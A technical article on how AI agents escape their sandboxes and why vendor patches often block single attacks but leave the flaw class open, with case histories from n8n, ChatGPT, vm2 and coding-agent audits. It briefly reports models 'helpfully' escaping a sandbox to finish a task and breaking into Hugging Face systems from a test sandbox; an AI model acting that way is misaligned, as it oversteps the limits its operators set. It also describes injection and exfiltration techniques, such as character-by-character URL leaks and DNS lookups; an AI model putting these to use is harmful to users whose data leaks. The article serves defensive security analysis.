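# Sandbox escape prompts in AI agents: why fixes stop single attacks and leave the vulnerability class open

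## What an agent sandbox is and what counts as fixing an escape

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program, called the harness, that carries out the model's requests, such as running a test or opening a web page. The harness returns the output to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way on a programmer's own files. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists their usual tools, including a file system, a command shell, the version-control program Git, and package managers, which download and install other people's code. Browsing and computer-use agents also get a browser or a whole desktop.

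An agent with a shell normally has the rights of the person who started it, so it can delete that person's photographs. To restrict it, developers use an agent sandbox, which is the set of technical limits on what an AI agent can read, change, run or contact. A sandbox escape is an effect outside those limits caused by the agent's actions, such as a change to a file in the owner's home folder when the agent should touch only one project. A sandbox escape prompt is text that leads an agent to take such actions.

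Vendors usually patch a published escape, which stops the reported attack. Whether the patch also stops closely similar attacks depends on what the failed limit was checking, and the layers of a sandbox differ considerably in what they check.

### The layers around an agent

Process isolation separates the programs an agent starts from the rest of the machine. *SideKernel* (2026) classifies the methods by where they place the boundary. Most sandboxes on a programmer's laptop, such as Apple's Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, rely on the operating system's kernel, the core program that every other program must go through to open a file or a connection. The agent's programs still share that kernel with everything else, so a flaw in the kernel can open a way out. A virtual machine gives the agent a kernel of its own. gVisor is an intermediate option that intercepts requests before they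 reach the real kernel. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* reports that gVisor adds almost no overhead to pure computation but slows work that opens and closes many files by up to 10 to 200 times, which is probably one reason why laptops use the kernel-based sandboxes instead. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, examined 14 sandbox products in four tiers of isolation and report a failure mode in every tier, including the strongest.

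File limits decide which folders the agent's programs can read and change. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's sandbox by default lets commands write only in the folder where the agent is working, but lets them read almost the entire computer, including the files where programmers keep cloud passwords. Users have to block access to those files themselves. Codex also limits writing to the workspace, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that a few folders inside it are read-only, including the one that holds Codex's settings. An agent that can change its own settings can then give itself wider permissions.

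Network limits decide which machines the agent can contact. Codex starts with the network off. Claude Code sends sandboxed traffic through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each requested host name against an allowlist, which names what is permitted and blocks everything else. A denylist names what is blocked and permits everything else. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes a partial denylist in Google's Gemini CLI, which removes variables with credential-like names before each command runs. The study also found that users must switch on Claude Code's sandbox. A sandbox needs both file and network limits. Anthropic points out that without the network limit a compromised agent could send out private keys, and without the file limit it could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access.

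Under command rules, the harness compares the text of each command with patterns before running it, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. In its guide to these rules, Anthropic warns that a blocking rule covers the form of the command Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program", because a differently written command can start the same program without matching the pattern.

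The last component is human approval. Slides from a UT Austin course reduce the whole arrangement to what the agent can touch and when it must ask. OpenAI's *Sandbox* makes the same division between technical boundaries and an approval policy. A well-documented weakness of approval is that users pay less attention as prompts pile up. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports this decline and found that users accepted roughly 93% of permission prompts. Adding the operating-system sandbox let Anthropic cut the number of prompts by 84%.

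Many agents run with few of these layers. *SideKernel* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most people who use coding agents run no sandbox. If a user has turned on Claude Code's sandbox but a required component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and then runs commands without the sandbox.

### Cooperative limits and enforced limits

The word "sandboxed" therefore covers setups that vary widely in strength. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, proposed in March 2026 by a developer who writes as georgebuilds, scores them on seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, file boundary, network boundary, credentials, action governance (which includes command rules) and audit. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4 and a second rating for how finely the operator can configure it. The network layer shows the range best because each strength score corresponds to a familiar mechanism.

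| Strength | Meaning | What it looks like for the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing limits the agent | Full network access |
| 1, cooperative | A program inside the sandbox can ignore the limit | Settings that name a proxy and rely on each program to use it |
| 2, software-enforced | A separate program applies the limit; an operator can reconfigure it | The system redirects all traffic through an inspecting proxy |
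| 3, kernel-enforced | The kernel refuses the action, and nobody can loosen the limit during the session | A kernel filter on addresses and ports |
| 4, structural | The thing to protect does not exist inside the sandbox | No network device at all |

The step from 1 to 2 matters most for escapes. A proxy setting is a convention that programs can ignore. Most common download tools follow it, but Anthropic's deployment guide notes that some programs connect directly. These programs need not be malicious. At strength 1, the limit holds only while every program in the sandbox uses the proxy, and an attacker who steers the agent can choose one that doesn't.

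aliathiullah's *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* reproduces the full scoring guide, under which cooperative enforcement scores 1 however sophisticated the proxy. A list of forbidden commands also scores 1, since an agent can get the same effect through a script or another tool. Human approval gets no score, on the grounds that the person is doing the governing. A layer with an escape hatch, a built-in way to run something outside the limits, can score at most 1.

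Claude Code's protection depends heavily on its configuration. georgebuilds gives it a 3 for compute, files and network. But by default, Claude may retry a failed command outside the sandbox if the user approves, which looks like an escape hatch in the guide's sense. An administrator can turn the retry off, and under the guide's rules scorers rate the strongest available mode, so the 3s presumably apply when the retry is off. Under the same rules, a product counts as addressing data theft only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. Claude Code gets a 1 for credentials, so on its own it would get partial credit.

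These scores are provisional, since the taxonomy is labeled version 1.0, pending community review. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, observes that nearly all the taxonomy's entries for 26 products are based on documentation, not hands-on tests. He tried the scale on an OpenAI test sandbox from which models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, but found that he couldn't score most layers from public accounts. The scale is still useful for sorting mechanisms, but much less useful for judging whether a particular product implements its mechanism correctly, and many escapes exploit implementation mistakes.

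### Two failures in one attack

A sandbox "limits what the agent can do, not what it chooses to do," as georgebuilds puts it. A sandbox escape prompt works only if the model follows an instruction it should not follow and the sandbox's enforcement then fails to stop the resulting action.

Defenses against the model's failure include training, system prompts (standing instructions from the developer) and classifiers that screen text or actions. Anthropic describes their effect as probabilistic. It reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and around 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Both figures are attack success rates (the share of attempts or of attack goals that succeed), but the first describes a single try and the second an attacker who can keep trying. In an adaptive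 attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack against the defense. A static attack dates from before the attacker knew the defense, so it usually makes the defense look stronger than it is.

Enforced limits have to stop the attacks that the model and its classifiers miss. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, a classifier looking for suspicious sources had nothing to flag. Blocking access to either the file or the address would have stopped the theft, however the model interpreted the prompt.

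A sandbox escape requires an agent to break the sandbox's limits, which distinguishes it from jailbreaks and prompt injection, though news reports often conflate the three. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model do something its training or filters were meant to prevent. For example, a user wraps a request for malware in a short story, and the chatbot writes the malware. This can happen without a sandbox. Prompt injection means instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as a web page or code file, which the agent then follows. A README, the introductory file of a software project, might tell the agent to delete the project's tests. If the agent obeys, the injection has worked, but the agent has stayed within the sandbox's limits because it deleted only files in the project folder. If it instead changed a file in the owner's home folder, that would be a sandbox escape. An escape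 can also happen without any hostile text. Anthropic says it has seen its models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task.

A vendor can stop a reported escape by blocking the prompt that steers the agent or by repairing the sandbox boundary. Filtering the reported wording or training the model to resist it leaves the hole in the boundary, and a different wording may lead the agent back to it. Repairing the boundary limits what the agent can reach but leaves it as easy to steer as before. Either fix stops the reported attack, so a demonstration that the attack no longer works doesn't show which fix the vendor made.

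### Blocked trigger, held invariant

Security engineers distinguish a flaw from its cause. An instance is one flaw together with a way to trigger it, such as an input that has a specific effect on a specific version. The root cause is the mistake in design or code that made the instance possible. A vulnerability class is all the flaws that share one root cause, whatever input or code path reveals them. A variant is a new attack that uses the same root cause as a known attack. The public catalog of software flaws gives each disclosed flaw its own number, called a CVE, so a count of CVEs is a count of instances and a poor guide to how many root causes produced them.

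Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a project folder came with its own settings, and Claude Code read and acted on them at startup, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. The other two attacks looked different from outside but had the same structure. All three fixes made Claude Code leave the project's settings alone until the user agreed to trust the folder.

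The rule in that remedy, that nothing in a project folder takes effect before consent, is more general than any of the three reports. It is a security invariant, a statement that must hold on every path through the program from an input to an effect. Fixing a report is logically different from holding an invariant. Let *X* be the set of all situations that can arise in the patched product, each a combination of input, settings and machine state. Write *escape*(*x*) when situation *x* ends in an effect outside the boundary, and let *r* be the situation in the report.

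- The patch blocks the reported trigger if *escape*(*r*) is false.
- The invariant holds if *escape*(*x*) is false for every *x* in *X*.

If the invariant holds, the trigger *r* is blocked, because *r* belongs to *X*. But blocking *r* doesn't guarantee the invariant, because another situation in *X* can still end outside the sandbox. A patch that stops the reported attack but still allows the invariant to be broken is an incomplete fix. An attack that exploits the remaining gap in the patched version is a patch bypass.

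Rerunning the researcher's attack tests only one member of *X*, which is for practical purposes endless. No number of passed tests can therefore establish the invariant, though a single counterexample can refute it. Confidence has to come from an argument about structure, usually that every route to the boundary passes through one checkpoint and that the checkpoint decides correctly. Either premise can fail. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes an agent, IronClaw, that runs its tools inside a restrictive WebAssembly runtime when it calls them directly, but not when it reaches them through a server that uses MCP, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. The first premise fails here because the tools reached through MCP bypass the runtime, even if the runtime itself is flawless.

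An invariant can also hold but be the wrong one. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only approved hosts, which had to include Anthropic's own service. A hidden instruction in a user's file led the agent to upload other files to that service, into an attacker's account. The upload followed the rule "contact only listed hosts", but users cared that their files go to no one else's account, and nothing enforced that until Anthropic changed its proxy to reject requests without the session's own token.

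### One folder, two checks

For example, suppose the designer of a small file-writing tool wants to maintain the invariant that the agent writes only inside the folder `/work/site`. The simplest check is a text comparison: the tool writes the file if the requested path begins with the characters `/work/site`.

But a path is a set of directions, and many different directions can lead to the same place. A neighboring folder called `/work/site-old` also begins with those characters. A path can start inside the folder and then use the standard notation for "go up one level" to leave it. The folder may also contain a symbolic link, a small file that redirects to another location, and the text of the path doesn't show the redirect.

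The other check first has the operating system resolve the path to the file's real location, following every upward step and every link. It then compares that location with the folder, name by name.

| Requested path | Real location | Text check | Location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary file in the folder | Inside | Allows | Allows |
| A file in the neighbor with the similar name | Outside | Allows, wrongly | Refuses |
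| A path that enters the folder and climbs out | Outside | Allows, wrongly | Refuses |
| A path through a link that leads elsewhere | Outside | Allows, wrongly | Refuses |
| A path that starts elsewhere and leads back in | Inside | Refuses, wrongly | Allows |

Suppose a researcher reports the similar-name attack. The designer patches the text check to require a slash after the folder name, which stops that attack. The climbing path still works until someone reports it and a second patch forbids the notation for going up a folder. The link still works after that, and no rule about spelling can catch it, because a path's spelling doesn't show where a link leads. Each patch stops the attack that was reported, but to hold the invariant, the designer would have had to foresee every kind of path that the operating system accepts, on every system where the tool runs, including those that treat capital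 and small letters as the same.

The location check works even for spellings that nobody has thought of yet, because each one still resolves to a location either inside or outside the folder. The invariant requires that the tool write to path *p* only if its real location, *loc*(*p*), lies in the folder, and the location check tests exactly that condition. Anthropic likewise advises resolving links in Cowork's shared folders before validating a path, because a link inside an authorized folder can lead outside it.

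The argument depends on two conditions, which any claim to have fixed the class should state. First, the tool must write to the same location it checked, and no other program can be able to swap in a new link between the check and the write. Second, every operation that changes files must go through the check, including shell commands, which can write files without using the tool. Kernel enforcement meets both conditions better than a check in the tool can, because the kernel resolves the path as it opens the file and applies the limit to every program the agent starts. A stronger fix, strength 4 in the taxonomy, is to give the agent a machine that contains only the project folder, so that there is nothing outside the folder to reach.

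### How wide is the class?

Whether the designer has now fixed "the class" depends on how broadly one defines it. If the class is just the missing slash, the first patch fixed it. If it is path confusion, meaning every case where checking a path's text gives the wrong answer about its location, the first two patches left it open and the location check closed it.

The vulnerability class can be defined more broadly to include any check that examines a name instead of the thing it names. Comparing path text is one example. A command rule checks how a command is written, but the effect depends on what the program does. A proxy has a similar weakness if it trusts the host name a program supplies and does not inspect the encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to use such a proxy to reach hosts outside the allowlist. Resolving file paths does not fix the command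 rule or the proxy.

The widest class consists of attacks in which untrusted text steers the agent. In *The Summer of Johann*, the software developer Willison (2025) summarized two weeks of daily disclosures by the researcher Johann Rehberger, covering agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, GitHub and others. The flaws included a folder check that compared only the start of a path and lists of approved domains that were too broad. Every attack started with an agent reading material that an attacker could influence. Some of the products had hardly any limits to escape, and Willison called these "simply insecure as designed". No equivalent of the location check is in general use for this class. An operating system can establish where a file really is, but whether a sentence is treated as an instruction is determined inside the model, where Anthropic expects protection never to be 100% effective.

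A vendor that resolves paths correctly on every route can truthfully say it has eliminated path confusion from its product. But the README that exploited the flaw can still influence the agent, and its next version may include instructions to open a network connection.

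## Case histories of products patched and then bypassed again

Attacks on a patched version usually show whether the patch enforces an invariant or only blocks a trigger. Three products have been attacked after patching often enough to provide a useful record: n8n, a platform for building automated workflows and AI agents; OpenAI's ChatGPT; and vm2, a software library for running untrusted JavaScript. In ChatGPT, the attack text sits in an email or file that the model reads, so the attacker has to steer the model before any limit matters. In n8n and vm2, the attacker writes code that goes straight to the sandbox, so those two records show how a boundary fails when no model is involved.

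### n8n's expression sandbox

n8n users fill in many workflow settings with expressions, short pieces of JavaScript that n8n evaluates while the workflow runs. Nehorai (2026) explains in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape* that n8n turns each expression into a function and runs it in the platform's main process. An expression that reaches that process's real objects can run commands on the server. Eilon Cohen (2026) adds in *n8n Sandbox Escape* that a single malicious user on n8n's shared cloud service could potentially have reached other customers' data.

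n8n therefore inspected each expression before running it. Fatih Çelik, in *n8n RCE(s)*, describes the checks he found when he started looking. n8n replaced dangerous global objects with harmless stand-ins and searched the raw text for one forbidden pattern. It then parsed the expression into a syntax tree, a diagram of the code with a node for each operation, and compared the property names in the tree with a denylist.

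The flaw he reported, CVE-2025-68613, became public in December 2025. Code inside an ordinary function could refer to the real global object instead of the stand-in, and the denylist lacked the property names it needed from there. The security company Rapid7 lists every version as vulnerable from 0.211.0 up to the fixed releases (1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0).

n8n's patch made two changes. It rewrote function calls of the kind Çelik had used, so that the function received an empty context, and it added three names to the denylist. Both changes fitted the reported attack closely. The rewriting applied only to a function that the expression spelled out and called on the spot, and the denylist only caught names that stood in the code as plain text. Çelik created his function another way and had the expression assemble the forbidden names while it ran. As he puts it, the patch blocked certain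 types of node in the syntax tree and left other types that do the same thing.

n8n's next fix was broader and changed when an existing second guard ran. This guard checked property names at run time, after any name built from pieces was complete. The code had skipped it for any node type whose internal name ended in "Literal", on the assumption that literals are constants, but template literals can contain computed expressions. n8n removed the exception, so any name it hadn't checked in advance went to the run-time guard. Çelik calls this a "Default Deny" policy, which is accurate for ordinary property access.

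JavaScript has other ways to read a property, though. One is destructuring, which copies a property from an object into a variable. n8n checked destructuring with separate code, which let the expression through when it couldn't work out the property's name. The sounder rule therefore covered only some of the ways to read a property. The same failure occurs when a file tool resolves paths correctly but the shell writes files without using that tool.

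n8n fixed this bypass under a new number, CVE-2026-25049, although Çelik says the two entries "could be considered the same vulnerability". Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026020960* (2026) likewise attributes the later flaw to an incomplete fix of the earlier one. He was far from alone in finding it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that n8n credited as many as ten researchers. One group, at Cohen's company Pillar Security, had its own round of patch and bypass: according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Critical Flaws in n8n AI Workflow Automation Platform Allow Complete Takeover*, Pillar found a way past n8n's patch 24 hours after its release. Version 2.4.0 then fixed both of Pillar's flaws in January. Yet on the 2.x line, the complete fix for CVE-2026-25049 came only with version 2.5.2, so 2.4.0 still had a hole that the same catalog number covers.

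Meanwhile Nehorai, a researcher at the software company JFrog, had found a different way past n8n's checker. The checker blocked a dangerous name when code used it as a property of an object, but treated the same name standing alone as an ordinary variable. JavaScript's old, long-discouraged `with` statement can make a standalone name refer to an object's property, so code could use it to reach the dangerous property without being blocked. JFrog published this flaw, CVE-2026-1470, on January 27, 2026.

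The series continued after the February fixes. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, has a February 25 entry for "additional exploits" in the same expression system. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65591* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, dates another to July 22, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026) dates one to September 8.

| Made public | Flaw in n8n expressions | Days since the row above | What the check missed |
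|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | CVE-2025-68613 | | The real global object, reachable from inside a function |
| January 27, 2026 | CVE-2026-1470 | 27 to 57 | A forbidden name standing alone |
| February 4 | CVE-2026-25049 | 8 | Names assembled at run time, and a second way to read a property |
| February 25 | CVE-2026-27577 | 21 | Several further expressions, which the entry does not describe |
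| July 22 | CVE-2026-65591 | 147 | Some property names computed at run time |
| September 8 | CVE-2026-86083 | 48 | A built-in function that the expression could replace |

The February 4 date comes from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026), which recorded n8n's updates that day. All the intervals run from one publication to the next. They are a poor measure of how long a bypass took to find, because several researchers were working at once and Pillar needed only a day.

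The September flaw differs in kind from the early ones. n8n's checker used a standard JavaScript function while generating code, and an expression could replace that function with its own. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86076* describes a closely related flaw in which an expression could overwrite the checking function itself. A longer denylist would not have helped much with either, because the attacker's code could change the environment the checker ran in.

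#### The Python runner

n8n also lets users run Python in a workflow step. The Python sandbox had a separate codebase built on the same idea, with a syntax tree and a denylist of built-in functions, and it failed in the same way. In CVE-2026-0863, Nehorai found that Python's text-formatting feature could look inside objects that the denylist was supposed to keep out of reach. That alone gave him only printed descriptions. But since version 3.10, Python's error objects have carried a reference to the object that caused the error, which gave him the object itself. A language update had weakened the sandbox, and Nehorai considers this a basic weakness of sandboxes that work by inspecting syntax.

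n8n fixed that flaw in versions 1.123.14, 2.3.5 and 2.4.2. Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260205104* (2026) reported another escape from the Python step on February 5, and n8n listed a third later that month, together with an escape from its separate JavaScript runner. The damage depends on where the runner sits. In the mode n8n recommends, Python runs in its own container, so an attacker who escapes the Python sandbox needs a further exploit to reach the host. In "Internal" mode it runs on the main machine, where one escape is enough.

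#### Did the new engine end the series?

n8n has since changed the design. Its n8n documentation describes an expression engine called "vm" that evaluates expressions in isolation and is now the default on the server. The older engine, which it calls "legacy" and plans to deprecate, runs them without isolation. In July, NVD's *CVE-2026-65591 Detail* still described the legacy engine as the default in the affected versions, so the switch was apparently a matter of that summer.

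Unlike the earlier patches, the change addresses the root cause. An attacker who gets a name past a denylist gains much less if the expression runs with no valuable objects in reach. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86083* reports that the September flaw affects only the legacy engine. That is encouraging, but it is one attack, designed for the legacy engine, and the new default had been in place for a few weeks at most. The n8n editor still used the legacy engine by default, and the new engine does not protect the Python runner. On the evidence so far, the series of expression flaws has ended only for servers that run the vm engine.

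### ChatGPT's outbound channel

n8n's record concerns code that breaks out. ChatGPT's concerns data that gets out, across a network limit that was supposed to keep it in.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads websites and, if the user connects them, emails and files. The security company's researchers sent an email with invisible instructions to a mailbox that Deep Research could read. The instructions led the agent to find an employee's name and home address in another message, add them to a URL and open it. Web servers can log the URLs that visitors request, so opening the URL delivered the data. The request came from OpenAI's computers, so the security tools of the user's employer could not detect it.

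The model refused direct requests and several disguised ones, and Radware revised the attack many times before it worked in all of the repeated tests. At the network level, ChatGPT already restricted the addresses from which it would display images in the user's browser, but Radware saw no comparable restriction on the addresses the agent could open itself.

Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on September 3. Radware's *ZombieAgent* later described the fix from the outside, reporting that ChatGPT could now open a web address only exactly as it had received it. The rule made sense because the private data had traveled in the part of the address that the agent added.

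Twenty-three days after the acknowledgment, on September 26, Radware reported a way around the rule. The attacker supplied a set of complete addresses, each standing for one character, and the agent opened the ones that spelled out the data. This complied with the rule because the agent didn't alter any of the addresses.

The rule couldn't work because an agent's choice among fixed addresses can itself carry data. If the agent can choose among *n* addresses and the attacker sees which one it opens, each request conveys up to log₂ *n* bits. With 26 letters, 10 digits and a space, *n* is 37 and each request conveys about 5.2 bits, or one character. A nine-character name that could leave in a single request before the fix took nine requests afterwards. The rule therefore slowed the leak by a factor of about the length of the message. Closing the channel completely would require either that private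 data not affect which address the agent opens or whether it opens one, or that the attacker be unable to observe the request. The rule met neither condition because it banned only one way of writing data into an address.

Radware found the same kind of gap in a second safeguard. To stop attackers from planting lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI had barred chats that used outside connections, such as Gmail, from using memory afterwards. But a chat could still use memory first and connections afterwards. OpenAI fixed the reported attack on December 16, 81 days after the report.

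The idea of leaking data one character at a time was already public. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Johann Rehberger recalls describing it in 2023, the year he first reported to OpenAI that ChatGPT could leak data by loading images. OpenAI added a check on links that December. He later found bypasses, and found that the macOS and iOS apps lacked the check. The security company Tenable got past it using Bing links that forward visitors to other sites, because the check always accepted addresses at bing.com. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Bugs Put Private Data at Risk* reports that Tenable's researchers also got data out one character at a time. At least one technique that didn't require the agent to build addresses had therefore been published before OpenAI restricted how the agent could build them.

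#### The public-address rule

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 28, 2026) describes a different test. An agent may open a web address automatically only if that exact address is already in the index of an OpenAI crawler, which records public addresses without access to anyone's conversations. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user. OpenAI doesn't mention ZombieAgent, and it is unclear whether this rule was the December fix or was added to it.

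The new rule is closer to an invariant because it concerns where an address came from. An address that existed before the conversation cannot have a user's secret written into it. The rule also stops an attacker who sets up a new batch of one-character addresses. OpenAI says it rejected a list of trusted sites partly because such sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere, the weakness Tenable had exploited.

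The rule still lets the agent choose among addresses. Someone who owns a large website may already have enough pages in the index to assign a separate page to each character, and according to Rehberger, OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper. He suggests stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session, which would limit how much an attacker could spell out. He concludes that attacks have become harder but the problem is not solved. OpenAI claims only that the rule prevents quiet leaks through the address itself, and even that claim needs qualifying if attackers can still get a few bits out.

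Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes one of the channels that the rule for web addresses does not cover. The sandbox where ChatGPT runs Python code blocked ordinary internet connections but could still look up domain names, and a lookup passes the requested name to outside servers. Check Point used these lookups to send out a summary of a patient's medical results and to send commands into the sandbox. OpenAI said it had already found the underlying problem itself. It finished deploying the fix on February 20, which was 23 days after it published the rule.

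The link rules still have some use, but users want their data to stay private, and each rule covered only one way it could leave: through an image, an edited address or an unknown address. The domain lookup was another way, which the rules didn't cover.

### vm2, the longest record

vm2 lets a program written for Node.js, the usual system for running JavaScript on servers, execute scripts from people it doesn't trust. BeyondMachines' *Critical Sandbox Escape in vm2 Library Allows Remote Code Execution* names code runners and chatbots among its typical users. The untrusted script shares a process with the program around it. vm2 therefore has to intercept every object that passes between the two, because a single unprotected object from the host side can be enough for an escape.

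The Hacker News (2026) lists seven escapes with catalog numbers from 2022 and 2023. After the last of them, in July 2023, the maintainer Patrik Simek announced that he was discontinuing the project. Developers rarely conclude that a sandbox is beyond repair and say so. But the project came back in late 2025, and its security page has described the 3.x versions as actively maintained since October of that year.

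The next critical escape appeared on January 26, 2026. It involved promises, the objects JavaScript uses for results that will arrive later. Code can attach a function to run when the result arrives, and vm2 has to clean what that function receives. OSV's *CVE-2026-22709* (2026) shows that vm2 did this for promises created inside the sandbox but not for global ones, which allowed a bypass. HackingPassion explains that JavaScript's asynchronous functions return global promises. The Hacker News reported that version 3.10.2 contained the fix, while BeyondMachines told users to go straight to 3.10.3.

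Ninety-eight days later, on May 4, GCVE (2026) published an escape from version 3.10.4 that works only on Node.js 25. Like the Python flaw in n8n, it depends on the version of the underlying platform, which the sandbox's developers don't control. The CyberSec Guru's *Security Alert* counts eleven distinct techniques in a batch of about a dozen vm2 flaws disclosed in 2026.

HackingPassion, a small site and a weaker source than the catalog entries, highlights two flaws that suggest earlier fixes were incomplete. One used the same gap in promise handling as the January escape. The other, CVE-2026-24120, bypasses the patch for CVE-2023-37466, one of the seven older flaws. If the site's account is right, the 2023 patch was incomplete when it was released, and about three years passed before anyone published a bypass.

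### What case histories can and cannot show

A single working bypass proves that a patch failed to enforce its invariant, and these histories contain many. They also show why the patches failed. n8n and vm2 publish their source code, so anyone can compare a patch with its bypass and confirm that the bypass used something the patch missed. The evidence for ChatGPT is somewhat weaker because outsiders cannot read OpenAI's code, and Radware inferred the rule on web addresses from ChatGPT's behavior.

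Published cases are a poor guide to how often patches fail, because a researcher who probes a patch and finds nothing rarely writes about it. In an invented example, vendors release 1,000 patches, researchers publish half of all the bypasses that exist, and someone writes up 1% of the patches that held. If 5% of the patches are incomplete, readers will find 25 failures and about 10 successes. If 30% are incomplete, they will find 150 failures and 7 successes. Failures make up most of the published cases either way, roughly 70% at the lower rate and more than 95% at the higher one, so a reader would have a hard time telling which rate was true.

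Uneven attention from researchers also skews these case histories. A serious flaw draws more researchers to the same product, as the ten names credited for CVE-2026-25049 suggest, and they find problems that may be just as common in products nobody is examining. Many of these researchers work for companies that sell security products. Their technical claims can be sound, but they have a commercial reason to publish failures and little reason to report that a fix held.

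Rehberger's post contains a possible example of a fix that held. In 2023 he also reported the image leak to Microsoft, because it affected Bing Chat. That May, Microsoft used a standard browser security feature to apply a general block on loading images. Rehberger describes the fix in one sentence and mentions no bypass. It may have held, or nobody may have tried very hard to break it. The long period without reported bypasses after vm2's 2023 patch shows how hard it is to tell. Measuring how often fixes hold requires a set of patches chosen by someone who didn't yet know how they turned out.

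## Audits that found the same flaws across many coding agents

A bypass in one product may come from one team's oversight, but if separate companies make the same mistake in separate code, the cause is probably a design they share. Five audits from 2025 and 2026 can help distinguish these causes because each attacked more than one agent. Most of the targets were coding agents that run on a programmer's own computer with the programmer's permissions.

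### Pillar Security's seven findings

Pillar Security, which got past n8n's patch within a day, covered the widest range of flaws. On July 20, it published *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), which reports seven findings in four products: the code editor Cursor, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file or sent a request that its sandbox's rules allowed, and a program outside the sandbox then acted on it.

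Cohen and colleagues sort the findings into four failure modes.

| Failure mode | Product | What the check missed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist | Antigravity | An operation that nobody had listed as dangerous | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Project settings that act as code | Antigravity | A settings file whose tasks run when a project opens | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
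| Project settings that act as code | Cursor | A Python program that the editor runs automatically | Fixed, with a public advisory |
| Project settings that act as code | Cursor | A Git folder with an unusual name | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Project settings that act as code | Cursor | Automatic commands in a settings file made for another agent | Fixed in version 3.0.0, CVE-2026-48124 |
| Command trusted by name | Codex CLI | An option that makes a display command write a file | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty |
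| Privileged local service | Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI | A background program with wider rights than the agent | Fixed in Cursor only |

The last flaw affected three products, so the seven findings cover nine cases of a flaw in a product. Vendors fixed five of these cases, four of them in Cursor.

### Denylists of dangerous operations

Antigravity's macOS sandbox uses Seatbelt, which applies a list of rules called a profile. *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains that Antigravity's profile allowed every operation except those it listed. This approach relies on developers being able to name every dangerous operation in an operating system.

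They had missed one that involved storage. macOS has a service that starts programs outside the sandbox of the program that requested them. As a safeguard, macOS marks the files that a sandboxed program creates, and the service will not start a marked file. Some kinds of storage cannot hold the mark, and Antigravity's profile did not stop the agent from using them. Apple had restricted a similar trick in 2023, but its restrictions had no effect under a profile this permissive.

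The attack worked only with Antigravity's stricter Secure Mode off, which is not the default, and with commands set to run without approval. Lisichkin argues that people choose these settings once they are tired of approving commands and trust the sandbox to protect them.

The narrow fix is to add the missing operation to the list. Closing the whole vulnerability class would require a profile that forbids everything except what the agent needs, which takes longer to write and breaks things at first. Codex CLI, Cursor and Gemini CLI already had profiles of that kind, and Lisichkin found that all three blocked this attack. The broader fix therefore worked in real products against an attack that their developers had not designed it for.

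Denylists fail in the same way outside coding agents. Cyera's *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* reports that seven products were exposed by the same architectural flaw in how they restricted Python from inside the language. That approach also failed in n8n's Python runner.

### Project files that act as code

Four of the seven flaws Pillar found come from assuming that a file in the project folder can do no harm by itself. Sandboxes let the agent write there because its job is to edit the project. But code editors also have helper programs that work outside the sandbox and read project files, and some of them run what they find.

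*Git directories do not have to be called .git* (Cohen, 2026) describes the clearest case. A Git repository's settings can name a program for Git to run, so Cursor blocked its agent from writing to the settings file at its usual path. Git also lets users keep those settings in a folder with another name, which Cursor's rule did not cover. When the agent created a repository with such a folder, Cursor's Git extension detected it and ran Git on it outside the sandbox, and Git started the program.

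Forbidding one more folder name would have stopped the reported attack, but Cohen recommends two broader changes. The sandbox should find the settings the way Git does, by following the repository's own pointer to them. The extension should also refuse to run helper programs from a repository the agent created until the user confirms. The second is probably stronger, since it would work even if the sandbox overlooked another way of arranging a repository.

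A denylist of the usual folder names would not have protected Python environments either. Cursor's Python extension looks for virtual environments, which are folders holding a project's own copy of Python, and runs that copy to learn its version. It recognizes these folders by their contents, whatever they are called. In *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, Lisichkin (2026) planted a program in folders called `data_cache` and `build_output`, and Cursor ran it in both. He suggests turning off the automatic search or forbidding the agent to write the files that make up an environment.

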